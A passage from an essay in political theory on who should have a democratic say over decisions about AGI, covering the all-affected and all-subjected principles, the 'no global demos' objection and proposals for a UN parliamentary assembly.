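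This is a serious problem for a vote on, say, a minority's schools. It matters less for AGI, because nearly everyone would have something at stake. The developers themselves expect as much. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever predicted in *Governance of superintelligence* that AI would bring "astonishing" economic growth and a better quality of life. If they are right, even Lagerspetz's strict test of a likely and significant effect would include nearly every adult on earth. Somebody who expects AGI to matter about as much as the spreadsheet would include fewer people. The size of the electorate therefore depends on how large AGI's effects are expected to be, and the companies that predict the largest effects have the weakest case for a small electorate.

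### Dahl's objection

Dahl thought the all-affected principle was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he also gave reasons to doubt it. A city's school policy and its zoning affect different sets of residents, so the principle, taken strictly, requires a different electorate for every decision. Dahl asked how a citizen could find time for them all. He already saw this tendency in the New York region, which had 1,467 separate political bodies, and in Fridley, Minnesota, whose residents lived under eleven layers of government.

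Theuns adds that somebody would have to decide who is affected each time. That person would need democratic backing too, which restarts the regress. And if every rule had its own electorate, neighbours would live under different rules, and nobody could know in advance which applied to whom. This instability is one reason the political theorist Sarah Song prefers electorates that follow state boundaries.

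Goodin's near-global electorate avoids this objection because it is the same for every decision, but most people would find it worse than the problem it solves. His later chapter makes the more moderate suggestion that distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them, much as federations divide powers between levels of government. A standing body with authority only over frontier AI could then have one stable electorate. This works only if decisions about AGI affect roughly the same people each time, so it helps to consider some of them separately.

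### Four decisions

| Decision | Whose interests it affects | Whom it binds by law | Whom it coerces in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Possibly everyone | Nobody outside the project | Nobody yet |
| Fixing what a model must obey | Users, and people about whom it helps to decide | Users, through terms they accept | People whose government enforces the model's decisions |
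| Restricting foreign access | People abroad who lose the model | US companies and some foreign firms | Those whom officials punish for evasion |
| Agreeing limits on capability | Possibly everyone | Nobody, while the limits are voluntary | Nobody, unless governments enforce them |

Under the all-subjected principle, people have a claim to a say only in decisions that bind them. A company that trains a model on its own chips binds nobody else by doing so, so people in Kenya have no claim to a say in it, however dangerous the result might be. A worldwide ban, however, would bind developers in every country, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought that enforcing one would take something like a global surveillance regime. Outsiders therefore have a stronger claim under this narrower principle to vote on banning AGI than on building it, which seems backwards to anyone who fears that building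 it could kill them. A defender of the principle can reply that danger calls for safety laws and a right to sue, but not necessarily a vote.

The company might also say that a training run is its own business. Goodin allows for this objection, since both principles determine only who votes on matters that should be put to a vote, and he relies on a separate principle of limited government to protect private life from public control. But a project that could endanger people on other continents is hard to count as private.

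A model's rules determine whose instructions it follows when instructions conflict, and what it refuses to do. Legally, these rules apply to ordinary people only through terms of service, which people can decline. But if a Kenyan ministry used an American model to decide who receives disability payments, applicants would be subject to the model's rules without having accepted any terms. They could vote against their own government, but that government could not rewrite the model's rules.

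*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats this kind of unauthorised private power as a threat to legitimacy. It proposes anchoring the rules in institutions that each political community already accepts, because no single global design would win recognition everywhere. That favours Kenya's own parliament over a world parliament. OpenAI's leaders were more ambitious in 2023. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs*, they wanted the public to democratically oversee AI's "bounds and defaults", meaning the limits on a system and how it behaves before users adjust it. They admitted they did not know how to design such a process, and company staff still write the documents.

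Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the US government had intervened twice in five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models. If an order barred American companies from serving Brazil, Brazilian hospitals that relied on the models would suffer, but the order would be addressed to the companies. US export rules do apply to some foreigners, such as a Malaysian firm that resells American AI chips without a licence. Under the legal version of the all-subjected principle, the chip reseller could claim a say but the hospitals could not, even though the hospitals might lose far more. Abizadeh's border argument does not obviously help the hospitals, since a supplier who stops selling uses no force against the customer.

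The hospital's claim to be affected is also disputable. Lagerspetz holds that only harms create a right to take part, and it is debatable whether withholding a benefit is a harm. Pakistan assumed that it is when it warned the Security Council about the denial of technology. That assumption is easier to accept for a hospital that has come to depend on a model than for one that never had it.

The last decision was still open in early December 2026. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits with a shared measure called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It is *e* raised to the power of the model's loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model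 gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of eight means the model was about as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The two men wanted safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their own post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, justifies the limits as a way to preserve humanity's control over its future.

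Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss makes a weak limit by itself because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. He added that laboratories could game the measure and would have a reason to put more effort into the stage it misses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more favourable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called loss a good candidate for one measure among several.

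A limit set too high could expose everyone to danger, and one set too low could delay medical treatments that people everywhere need. Nearly everyone therefore has a claim to a say under the all-affected principle, which covers anyone a decision affects. The all-subjected principle covers only those a decision binds, so nobody outside the laboratories has a claim under it if the limits are the laboratories' own promises. A statute or treaty with the same content would also bind developers in Paris and Shenzhen, who would then gain a claim. A mass vote is a poor way to choose a technical measure such as perplexity. But how much danger to accept, and for what benefit, is not a technical question, and expertise in training models gives nobody special authority to answer it.

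The two principles agree on who should have a say when somebody enforces a worldwide rule, but they disagree when a private company's actions in its own country change lives in other countries. Most decisions about AGI in 2026 are of the second kind.

### If an AGI project came to govern

The gap between the two principles would close if an AGI project came to rule people abroad, as a company has done before. In the early eighteenth century the East India Company was a trading firm whose decisions affected weavers in Bengal. In 1765 it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it had an army to back its demands. The weavers were then its subjects as well as its suppliers. Shareholders in London elected its directors, and the weavers had no say, though under either principle they should have had one.

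An AGI project might gain power comparable to a government's without taking territory. The research organisation Forethought has outlined a project that effectively becomes a world government. Outsiders would then be subject to the project's power, not merely affected by it, so even a theorist who rejects the all-affected principle as too loose would have to include them. This is the strongest philosophical argument for giving foreigners a vote over a US-controlled AGI project, but it depends on several conditions.

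The project would have to be able to impose its decisions, by force or by controlling something people cannot do without. Even great influence would not be enough. People would need to have no realistic alternative, and their governments would have to be unable to protect them by, for instance, regulating the project or switching to a rival. Frontier companies do not have that kind of power now. When American models blocked Hugging Face's engineers in the summer of 2026, the engineers turned to an open Chinese model.

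Two further conditions are philosophical. First, actual coercion must count as subjection even when the ruler claims no legal authority, because a company that ruled by threatening to withdraw its service might never claim any. Second, if a company rather than the US government were in charge, the principle would have to cover private rulers. Neither condition seems hard to accept, since it would be odd to deny that the weavers of Bengal had a claim just because their ruler was a business.

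It is harder to decide when outsiders should get a say. Once a project could govern the world, it could also refuse to give the world a say, so outsiders need one beforehand. But at that point they are only possibly subjected to its rule. If possible subjection is enough, Goodin's argument applies again and the narrower principle loses the precision that made it attractive. Requiring a serious probability of subjection would revive the dispute over forecasts. Gray suggests looking instead at who has power over whom before any particular decision comes up. A country whose hospitals, banks and tax office all run on one American model is exposed to the company's choices even while the company behaves well. On that view, a country's claim to a say grows with its dependence and doesn't have to wait until a world government appears.

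### Why democracy should reach AI at all

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, have applied these questions to AI more directly than most. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they conclude that because AI affects everyone, both its development and its deployment should "arguably" be under democratic control. All four decisions would qualify on that account. They then ask what should be under such control, who should have a say and how. They argue that the answers depend on why we value democracy and what reasons we have to extend it to AI.

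Much of the disagreement about who should have a say comes from people valuing democracy for different reasons. Someone who values it because it protects people's interests has reason to start with those affected by a decision, and perhaps to give more say to those with more to lose. Someone who values it because nobody should live under rules that others impose will start with those subject to the rules, and will want them to count equally. Someone who cares only about good decisions might accept a panel of experts.

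In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), Erman and Furendal object to judging AI governance by its results alone, because that neglects how people reach the decisions. In their comment *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they argue that the people AI affects should choose the goals of governance together, on equal terms. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues allow for people to do this through representatives in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

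The comment also separates "democratic agents", whom people have authorised to decide on their behalf, from "agents of democracy", which strengthen values such as transparency without that authority. In the November exchange, OpenAI gave its rivals a clearer view of its progress by releasing its loss figures, and Anthropic followed. Both companies served transparency, as agents of democracy do, but nobody had authorised either of them to set limits for the rest of the world. In a later chapter, *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), Erman and Furendal argue that legitimate governance needs binding law and warn that control by powerful states and corporations could entrench global hierarchies.

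The claim that everyone affected by AI should have a say in it is too broad as it stands. Electricity affects everyone, but nobody proposes a world vote on each power station. A say has to be justified for particular decisions, and the case is far stronger for training a frontier model than for setting the tone of a customer-service chatbot. The fact that AI affects everyone also does not imply that everyone should have an equal say.

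### A say without an equal vote

A friend of Dahl's in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them. Lagerspetz, who is Finnish, accepts that American decisions may affect him more than those of his own government. He thinks this may oblige the US government to consider his interests but gives him no right to take part in American politics.

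Lagerspetz thinks that being affected by a decision gives people a right to be heard. Depending on the setting, that might mean a right to be informed and consulted, to complain or appeal, or sometimes to demand that the decision-maker reconsider. These are mostly the first two grades of institutional voice. An equal vote needs a further reason, and Lagerspetz finds it in citizenship. A state acts in the name of all its citizens, so each has an equal part in its decisions, including those that don't affect her. People under the power of an AGI project would not be its citizens, but the all-subjected principle would support their claim to an equal vote. None of this supports the fourth grade, a right to block. If decisions that affect everyone needed everyone's approval, one person among eight billion could stop any of them.

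There is also a case for unequal votes. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, observes that if democracy is a way of adding up interests, giving people influence in proportion to their stakes seems to fit best. Unequal voting has a discouraging history, however. Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave each voter between 1 and 100 votes according to the tax he paid, and defenders of such systems argued that those who paid more had more at stake. Investors with billions of dollars in data centres could make the same argument about AGI, but so could a call-centre worker in Manila who is about to lose her livelihood, and somebody would have to decide whose stake was greater.

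Giving people a say in proportion to their stake in a decision gets easier as the danger grows. If a training run could kill everyone, each person's life is at stake, so a proportional say is roughly an equal one. Restricting access to a model, by contrast, might cripple a hospital in one country and go unnoticed in the next, so consulting the people who depend on the model makes more sense than a global ballot.

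Goodin's *Global Democracy: In the Beginning* (2010) points out that equal votes also came late in the history of national democracy. Rulers first had to answer to a few people and only much later to the whole adult population, so a world chamber elected by population may be the wrong place to begin. An early step for AGI might be a duty to announce a large training run, hear objections from abroad and give reasons for going ahead. Outsiders could not count on further rights following automatically. Goodin notes in a more recent chapter that the middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 were not eager to share it with the workers who had helped them win it.

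## The objection that there is no global people

People everywhere might deserve a say over AGI and still be unable to use one together. A vote settles a question only if the losing side goes along with the result, and many theorists think that only the members of an established people will do that. Their word for such a people is *demos*, the Greek root of "democracy". The objection itself is short:

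1. Democracy needs a demos.
2. The world's population is not a demos.
3. Global democracy is therefore impossible, or would do harm if somebody set it up anyway.

Most of the reasoning behind this objection comes from a 1990s debate about a much smaller population, the roughly 350 million inhabitants of what became the European Union.

### A parliament without a people

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the European Union and started most of its members toward a common currency. German opponents argued before the Federal Constitutional Court that their votes would mean little if the parliament they elected gave up its main decisions to Brussels. A government handout in GHDI's *Constitutional Reservations against Maastricht Dismissed* (1993) records that the court found the treaty constitutional in October 1993 and that Germany ratified it.

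The judges nevertheless held that the Union drew its democratic authority mainly from the peoples of its member states, so each state had to keep enough important tasks for its own people to decide. *Staatsvolk and homogeneity* quotes the passage, which describes such a people as relatively homogeneous and as using its state to give legal form to whatever unites it.

In *The State "über alles"*, the legal scholar Joseph Weiler (1995) reconstructed the theory behind the judgment and named it the No Demos thesis. According to this thesis, the members of a people feel a shared destiny and loyalty, which grow out of a common language, history and customs and, in less guarded versions, a common ethnic origin or religion. On this view, a minority accepts a majority's decision because both belong to the same people.

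Weiler illustrates the thesis by imagining that Germany annexes Denmark and promises the Danes full representation in the German parliament. The Danes would be appalled, but only partly because Germans would always outnumber them, since the German Greens were a permanent minority too. Their deeper complaint would be that Germans have no right to make laws for Danes. By the same logic, a European parliament without a European people has "only slightly more legitimacy than the writ of an emperor". Countries can still cooperate by treaty, since each government answers to its own parliament and can withdraw.

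The court left open the possibility that a European people might one day emerge. Harder versions of the thesis treat that as unrealistic and unwelcome. Weiler called the decision "sad, even pathetic", because the judges had relied on an idea of the people close to the one used to exclude Jews and other minorities. He also pointed out that they contradicted themselves. They said that the European Parliament would give the Union more legitimacy as the Union's powers grew, but their argument implied that a parliament without a people has almost none to give.

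Two years after the judgment, Dieter Grimm, a judge in the court's other chamber, denied that a European people existed and questioned whether Europe should have a constitution. According to Hwang's *Konstitutionalisierung jenseits der Demokratie?*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied that democracy does not need a people that exists before politics. *The paradox of ‘the people’* explains that he distinguished such a community from a nation of citizens, who share rights and procedures.

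Habermas's evidence was that nation-states had slowly built solidarity among strangers, and *Habermas and the Preservation of European Modernity* reports his conclusion that this process need not stop at national borders. In France, for example, an official count in 1863 found that about a quarter of the population lived in communes where people spoke no French. Over the following decades, schools, military service, railways and newspapers made them part of a national public. But France already had a state to build the schools and conscript the young men, and there is no world state to do the same for humanity.

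Habermas also argued, in *Why Europe Needs a Constitution*, that Europeans distrusted one another partly because officials made decisions out of sight and gave citizens no chance to take part. If so, it is a mistake to make participation wait for trust. He wanted citizens who had learnt to be "both national citizens and European citizens in one" (*In favour of a strong Europe*).

Events since then have given each side some support. The European Parliament has gained considerable power without a European people appearing first. But in September 2015 the Union's interior ministers voted by majority to spread 120,000 asylum seekers among the member states, with Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic voting against. Hungary then took none, and in 2020 the Union's highest court found that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken their obligations.

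Sharing money has gone better in Europe than some sceptics expected. *Does Europe Need a Demos to Be Truly Democratic?* lists Grimm among several scholars who thought Europe lacked the common identity that redistribution requires. In 2020, however, EU member states agreed to borrow up to €750 billion together for recovery from the pandemic and to give out more than half of it as grants, with the largest shares going to Italy and Spain. The decision was unanimous, so no government had to accept being outvoted.

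Kantner (2006) offers a way to reconcile these cases. She argues that the European Union can conduct everyday politics legitimately without a strong shared identity, but that citizens need some common ethical understanding before the Union takes over morally sensitive fields. Asylum is such a field, and deciding how much danger to accept from AGI would surely be another.

### Who is entitled and who is able

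The word "demos" has two meanings, and much of the objection's force comes from confusing them. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) distinguish the two in *Can there be a global demos?* A demos can be the set of people entitled to take part in a decision, which the all-affected and all-subjected principles are meant to identify. It can also be a group able to govern itself democratically. Iraqis were entitled to govern Iraq after the American invasion of 2003, but for some time they were too bitterly divided to do it together. Conversely, the members of a chess club may govern themselves well and have no claim to run the town.

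In 2014 the political theorist Laura Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, used this distinction to examine the objection. She asked whether global democracy is an ideal worth pursuing, and set three conditions that any such ideal must meet:

- It must be desirable. Valentini judges this by democratic values, above all equal respect for people as capable of directing their own lives.
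- It must not be infeasible. An ideal fails if it is incompatible with human nature or if no path leads to it, or near it, from the present world.
- People must be able to reach it at an acceptable moral cost. A just world that only a third world war could bring about would fail here.

She deliberately makes the feasibility condition easy to meet. An ideal meets it until somebody shows that the ideal cannot be achieved. Nobody in a slave-owning society could have proved how abolition would come about or what would replace slavery, but abolition was still worth pursuing.

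### What the critics think is missing

The critics' best arguments are about whether people could govern themselves democratically on a global scale. Robert Dahl argued that a larger political unit can deal with larger problems, but each citizen has less influence in it and must leave more to representatives. A world assembly could perhaps do something about AGI, which a town council can't, but if it had 800 members, each would represent ten million people on average.

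Dahl also doubted that voters could control such a body. Even in well-established democracies, few people follow foreign policy closely, and leaders settle most of it among themselves. He saw no reason why voters would do better with even more remote institutions. A larger population is also more varied, so any policy is likely to hurt some group badly, and people need a strong common political culture to accept such losses.

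Robert Keohane, an American scholar of international relations, thinks the world lacks a public, meaning a population that feels its future is shared and regularly discusses political questions across the whole group. Representatives behave better when the people they represent are watching them and discussing what they see. A Peruvian and a Pole who disliked the same vote in a world assembly would probably never learn that they agreed.

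The British philosopher David Miller argues that democracy requires "sufficient convergence of interests and belief" among those who take part. Trust makes compromise possible, because a group will give way now if it expects others to give way later. People also need enough shared principles for one side's reasons to count as reasons for the other. Northern Ireland shows what can happen without these conditions. From 1921 to 1972 it had a common language and regular elections, all won by the same unionist party. Many in the nationalist minority never accepted that winning gave unionists the right to rule them.

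Sarah Song adds that the state provides conditions that democracy needs. It protects the rights that let people take part as equals, and it is the main place where they develop solidarity. It also keeps the electorate stable, so voters can use the next election to punish a politician who let them down. If the electorate changed with every issue, those voters might never get that chance.

These arguments are plausible, but they rest on less evidence than their proponents' reputations might suggest. In *The Universal Republic*, Koenig-Archibugi (2024) argues that Dahl and Keohane approached global democracy "impressionistically", without the systematic methods they used on other subjects. He uses data on democracy and the conditions associated with it to simulate a democratic world state, and concludes that one could be established and last. This at least tests the critics' assumptions against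 evidence. But he still has to extrapolate from existing countries to a state unlike any of them, with eight billion inhabitants and several nuclear-armed governments that would have to give up final authority.

### Valentini's four readings of the objection

Valentini finds four separate claims inside the slogan "no global demos, no global democracy", and rejects all but one.

One version of the objection holds that global democracy is undesirable because no decision applies to everybody, so no worldwide group is entitled to take part. Valentini thinks this is false whether membership depends on being coerced or on being affected. Border controls restrict everyone's movement by force, and the philosopher Eric Cavallero has argued that international property rules also coerce people worldwide. Trade, finance and climate change plainly affect nearly everyone. Miller objects that a border guard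 only prevents people from doing one thing and does not force them to do another. Valentini replies that closing off all of a person's options but one is in effect coercion, and that tax law could equally be described as mere prevention, since it stops people from keeping their whole income.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano has a better objection, which is that people should have an equal say only when their stakes are roughly equal over time. He believes this is true within a country but not across the world. For example, rising seas could submerge the Maldives but would leave most of Britain above water. Valentini answers that democracy can give people a say in proportion to their stakes. This preserves the claim that a worldwide group is entitled to take part, but it undermines the case for equal votes in a world parliament on any issue where stakes differ widely.

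On another reading, the objection is that global democracy is infeasible now because the world's people cannot yet govern themselves together. She agrees with the critics on this point, because too many people reject basic individual rights and different peoples have good reason to mistrust one another. She also doubts that a narrower institution would escape the problem. In her example, a democratic climate organisation votes to hold polluters responsible, and the United States has to admit millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. She finds such a vote almost unthinkable and American compliance even harder to imagine.

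The European asylum dispute suggests that she is right about the vote. Her point about compliance, however, is partly about power. The United States could refuse an order because it is powerful, even if the rest of the world formed a demos. A small country under the same order might have to give in.

A more sweeping version of the objection says that the world's people could never become able to govern themselves. Some supporters think solidarity cannot extend to all of humanity. Valentini replies that large countries already manage with modest trust between strangers, and that an unemployed Spaniard may feel closer to an unemployed American than to a Spanish banker. Others, following Kant and John Rawls, doubt that people with such different moral outlooks could freely agree on political principles. Valentini answers that democracy requires agreement only on some fundamentals, and that Canada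 and India have remained democratic despite deep differences, though she grants that both are tiny compared with the world.

Dahl and Christiano raise the harder problem that voters already struggle to follow national politics. Parties help by sorting through information and offering voters a manageable choice. Valentini sees no reason in principle why global parties could not do this too, and points out that members of the European Parliament have tended to vote with their party rather than their country. She does not accept Robert Goodin and Alexander Wendt's predictions that global democracy or a world state is more or less inevitable, but their arguments describe possible routes, which is enough for her purposes.

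The remaining version of the objection concerns the moral harm of creating a global people. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, Valentini imagines a critic who says that peoples form by fighting a tyrant, so a global people would first need a global tyrant. An AGI project that came to govern the world would fit that description, and might well be impossible to overthrow. Valentini points to a safer route, based on the American political scientist Daniel Deudney's argument that communities often accept a common government because they are too dangerous to one another without it, as nuclear-armed states now are.

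Valentini therefore accepts only the "infeasible now" reading of the objection, and she thinks it leaves the ideal intact. She recommends pursuing the ideal carefully, by strengthening international law and building the trust that global democracy would need. This is persuasive for an ideal with no deadline, but AGI may impose one. Schools and newspapers took decades to make a French public, whereas the complexity of the tasks that AI can handle doubles every few months. If the important decisions come within the next ten years or so, a global demos that might exist in 2100 would come too late, so even temporary infeasibility may be a serious objection.

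### A people for one issue at a time

List and Koenig-Archibugi define a demos in a way that could let global democracy begin sooner. For them, a demos is a group with the capacity to organise itself democratically and function much like a state, forming views and acting on them, even if it has not yet done so. A group may have this capacity on one issue and lack it on another. The world's population might be able to decide about war crimes together long before it could agree on taxes or marriage law.

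They suggest two practical tests. The first is coherence: the group must have a consistent collective view to act on. This can fail even when every individual is perfectly consistent, and their main example, the negotiations in the 1990s over an International Criminal Court, shows how. Governments fell into three camps:

- The "like-minded" states wanted a strong, independent court. Their second choice was a court under the UN Security Council, and their last was a weak court.
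- The "conservative" states wanted a weak court or none. They feared the great powers, so they preferred even a strong independent court to one that the Security Council controlled.
- The "restrictive" states wanted the Council in control. Their second choice was a weak court, because a strong one might prosecute their own soldiers.

If no camp had a majority, any two could outvote the third. The like-minded and conservative states would prefer a strong court to one under the Council. The like-minded and restrictive states would prefer a court under the Council to a weak one, and the conservative and restrictive states would prefer a weak court to a strong one. Each option would lose a majority vote to one of the others, so nobody could say what the group as a whole wanted.

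The other test is cohesion, which means that the members' disagreements have enough structure for them to live with a collective decision. List and Koenig-Archibugi look for "meta-agreement", where people agree on what a question is about even if they want different answers. Suppose everyone sees a dispute as a choice along one line, say from strict to lenient, and likes options less the further they are from a favourite point. Majority preferences then cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three options, at least one is nobody's last choice and can serve as a compromise. As a rough measure of cohesion, they use the largest share of the group whose preferences fit such a pattern. If the three camps were equal in size, the score would be two-thirds, because any two of them would fit together but all three would not.

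The deadlock ended after officials, lawyers and campaigners organised conferences and workshops, translated documents and advised delegations from small countries. By July 1998 most undecided governments had come to support a strong court, and its statute passed by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. List and Koenig-Archibugi credit much of the shift to discussion, since the like-minded states made little use of threats or rewards.

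The case shows that deliberation across borders can change positions, but it is much weaker evidence that the world's people could accept defeat. Most of those who changed their minds were diplomats, and List and Koenig-Archibugi admit that governments are a poor stand-in for populations. The United States voted against the statute. China, India and the United States, which together have more than a third of the world's inhabitants, have never joined. The supporters built a court for themselves and anyone else who wanted to join, which is a real achievement but one that a treaty can deliver.

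### One vote on AGI

A world assembly with binding powers might have to choose how fast AI should advance. One option would bar developers from training a more capable model until independent inspectors accept its safeguards, which might delay new medicines and economic growth by years. The other would let development continue at its present speed, bringing those benefits sooner but with more danger.

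With only two options, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, so the vote passes the coherence test. But somebody had to reduce the question to two options. Many poorer countries would want to add a third, in which development stays fast and developers must share their best models with everyone. Suppose the world then divides into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
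|---|---|---|---|
| People who mainly fear the danger | Slow | Fast and shared | Fast, on the companies' terms |
| People who mainly fear being left behind | Fast and shared | Fast, on the companies' terms | Slow |
| People who want their own country to stay ahead | Fast, on the companies' terms | Slow | Fast and shared |

Each ranking makes sense. The third group would rather everyone slowed down than have rivals get the best models. But "slow" beats "fast and shared", "fast and shared" beats "fast, on the companies' terms", and "fast, on the companies' terms" beats "slow", each by two to one. Whoever set the order of the votes could therefore choose the winner.

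The example is invented, and List and Koenig-Archibugi report that researchers have found surprisingly few such cycles in real preferences, though the two knew of no study that had looked across borders. But the underlying disagreement is real. At the UN's first Global Dialogue, delegations talked more about access to AI than about threats to peace. Many governments are asking who gets the technology, while others are asking whether anyone should build it yet. Deliberation could reduce this lack of meta-agreement. If people who want their country to stay ahead became convinced that sharing was safe, and moved "slow" to last place, then "fast and shared" would be nobody's last choice and would beat both alternatives.

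Language is probably the smallest obstacle to deliberation among so many people. In 2009, a project called Europolis brought about 350 citizens from all 27 member states of the European Union to Brussels, where they discussed immigration and climate change through interpreters. But they had briefing papers and a weekend set aside for discussion, which a global electorate would not have. Most voters would learn about the AGI vote from national media, some of them under state control, or would ask a chatbot made by one of the companies whose future was at stake. There would also be no global party that voters could punish at the next election for misleading them about the danger.

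Accepting defeat in the vote would be harder. If "slow" won, a woman in Lagos with an incurable cancer might die waiting for a drug that faster progress would have produced, and if "fast" won, a father in Oslo might believe that strangers had gambled with his children's lives. Miller's reason for accepting defeat, that your turn will come, is less persuasive when one decision could be irreversible, especially for the slow side. Supporters of the fast path could demand a new vote every year, and most of them would still be alive to cast it, but if the slow side's fears were justified, its supporters might never get another vote.

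When Held speaks of communities of fate, he relies on something like the idea that a common danger would bring people together. Will Kymlicka, whom List and Koenig-Archibugi quote, replies that facing the same forces does not make people such a community unless they care about each other's fate. Many people tell pollsters that they would like a world parliament, but that is a weaker commitment than promising to obey it after losing a vote on which they think their lives depend.

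The AGI case is less hopeless than this suggests, for two reasons. First, a decision to slow down could work without the active cooperation of eight billion people, because only a few companies and governments would have to obey it. Whether anyone could make them obey is a question of power. *Democratizing global ‘bodies politic’* argues that theorists should consider what an institution has the capacity to do as well as who belongs to its electorate. A vote that nobody could carry out would be a poor test of whether people would accept losing. Second, national electorates might also struggle to accept defeat on whether to slow down AGI, even one like the American electorate, whose members share a state and a constitution.

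The No Demos thesis is also a problem for anyone who would leave AGI to the United States. If Germans may not make laws for Danes, even when Danes have seats in the parliament, it is hard to see why American voters should decide how much danger Kenyans live with when Kenyans have no seats. A defender could say that imposing a risk on people is different from ruling them. This is the old disagreement over whether people are owed a say in decisions that affect them or only in those they are subjected to. But if the comparison holds, the thesis counts against unilateral American decisions at least as strongly as against a world parliament. Under the thesis, the remedy would be a treaty that both Kenya and the United States agreed to.

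How much the objection matters also depends on how much say an institution gives people. People can receive information, or give their views before a decision, without agreeing to obey one another, so neither right requires a demos. A veto requires less trust than a majority vote because nobody who holds one can be outvoted, though vetoes often lead to deadlock. The objection is strongest against binding majority votes. The world's people do not yet seem able to hold such a vote on whether to take a slower or faster path to AGI and accept the result.

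## What a UN parliamentary assembly would look like

The campaign for a UN parliamentary assembly (UNPA) proposes to start with a mostly consultative body. The world's population would not need to become a single people before such a body could give advice. *Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly*, a statement by Democracy Without Borders, which coordinates the campaign, describes an assembly whose first members could come from national parliaments and which would gain powers as it became more democratic.

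Supporters have published several designs. The most detailed is the Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024), in which lawyers, academics and former diplomats rewrote the UN's founding treaty article by article. Andreas Bummel, who runs Democracy Without Borders, helped to draft it and had earlier written a study of how to share out the seats. The designs therefore agree on a good deal, and most of the evidence that they would work comes from their supporters.

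### Members

Most of the first delegates would be national legislators. Each parliament would choose some of its own members, roughly in proportion to party strength, so the opposition would get seats too. In the General Assembly, by contrast, a country's diplomats represent its government. In a parliamentary assembly, a Canadian Liberal and a Canadian Conservative could argue against each other, and each could vote with like-minded delegates from Ghana or Japan. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly expects members to sit in cross-border political groups and vote as individuals.

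Bummel's study, which the campaign summarised in *A democratic world parliament is possible, study concludes* (2009), gives every country at least two seats, so that the majority and the minority in its parliament can each have one. This would work less well for Tuvalu, whose sixteen members of parliament belong to no party, than for a country with a two-party parliament.

Countries could let voters elect their delegates from the beginning. The Global Governance Forum's draft leaves that choice to each state but encourages direct election, which the campaign eventually wants everywhere. To make delegates independent, the draft bars governments from instructing them and excludes anyone who holds executive office at home or a post at the UN. Delegates may serve at most two four-year terms and have legal immunity like that of UN staff.

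A delegate would also keep her UN seat if she lost her seat at home. This would protect her from a government that wanted to punish her, but also from her own voters. A Canadian delegate who was voted out at home could go on representing Canada for most of four years. Until delegates were directly elected, voters could judge their work at the UN only in national elections, where voters would mostly be thinking about domestic issues such as taxes and hospitals.

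The campaign is open to reserving some seats for indigenous peoples and minorities, and to adding delegates from regional parliaments. However, the Forum's draft allocates seats to states and leaves open whether stateless groups should get any. Archibugi and Held wanted these groups to have a voice.

The full assembly would initially meet for a few weeks every year or two. Its committees could meet more often and in different parts of the world, so they would probably do most of the work on a fast-moving subject.

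### Powers

At first the assembly would only advise. It could debate almost anything on the General Assembly's agenda and send recommendations there or to the Security Council. The campaign accepts one restriction from the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters. An American delegate might argue that a training run in Texas is such a matter, but the General Assembly debated apartheid for decades despite South Africa's objection that it was a domestic issue.

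In the next stage the assembly would examine the UN's work. The campaign's list of possible rights includes questioning the Secretary-General and other senior officials, proposing amendments to draft resolutions, alerting the Security Council to dangerous situations and putting legal questions to the International Court of Justice. The assembly could also investigate fraud and waste alongside the UN's own inspectors. Later it might also scrutinize the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, but these are legally separate bodies, so their member states would have to agree.

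After that, the assembly would make some decisions jointly with the General Assembly. The campaign suggests the UN budget and the choice of Secretary-General. Each body could then block the other, so the people's representatives would have a vote and a block, the third and fourth grades of institutional voice, over the running of the UN. In the final stage, the two bodies would become chambers of a world parliament. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018), such a parliament could pass framework directives, which each country would write into its own law, and regulations that would apply everywhere at once.

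Until that last stage, nearly all these powers concern the UN itself. A right to question the Secretary-General is most useful on matters the UN decides, such as peacekeeping missions or aid programmes. The assembly could invite the head of an AI company or an American cabinet secretary to a hearing, but neither would have to come.

The Global Governance Forum's draft would make advice harder to ignore. A state that received a recommendation from either assembly would have to consider it promptly and report what it had done, or explain publicly why it had done nothing. The assemblies would still have only a right to be consulted, since the state could refuse.

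### Sharing out the seats

Treating states as equals would mean giving India and Tuvalu the same number of seats, as the General Assembly does with votes, although India has about 154,000 times as many inhabitants. Those who want to treat people as equals would instead allocate seats by population. The campaign rejects strict proportionality because the 128 least populous states would together have only about 8 per cent of the delegates.

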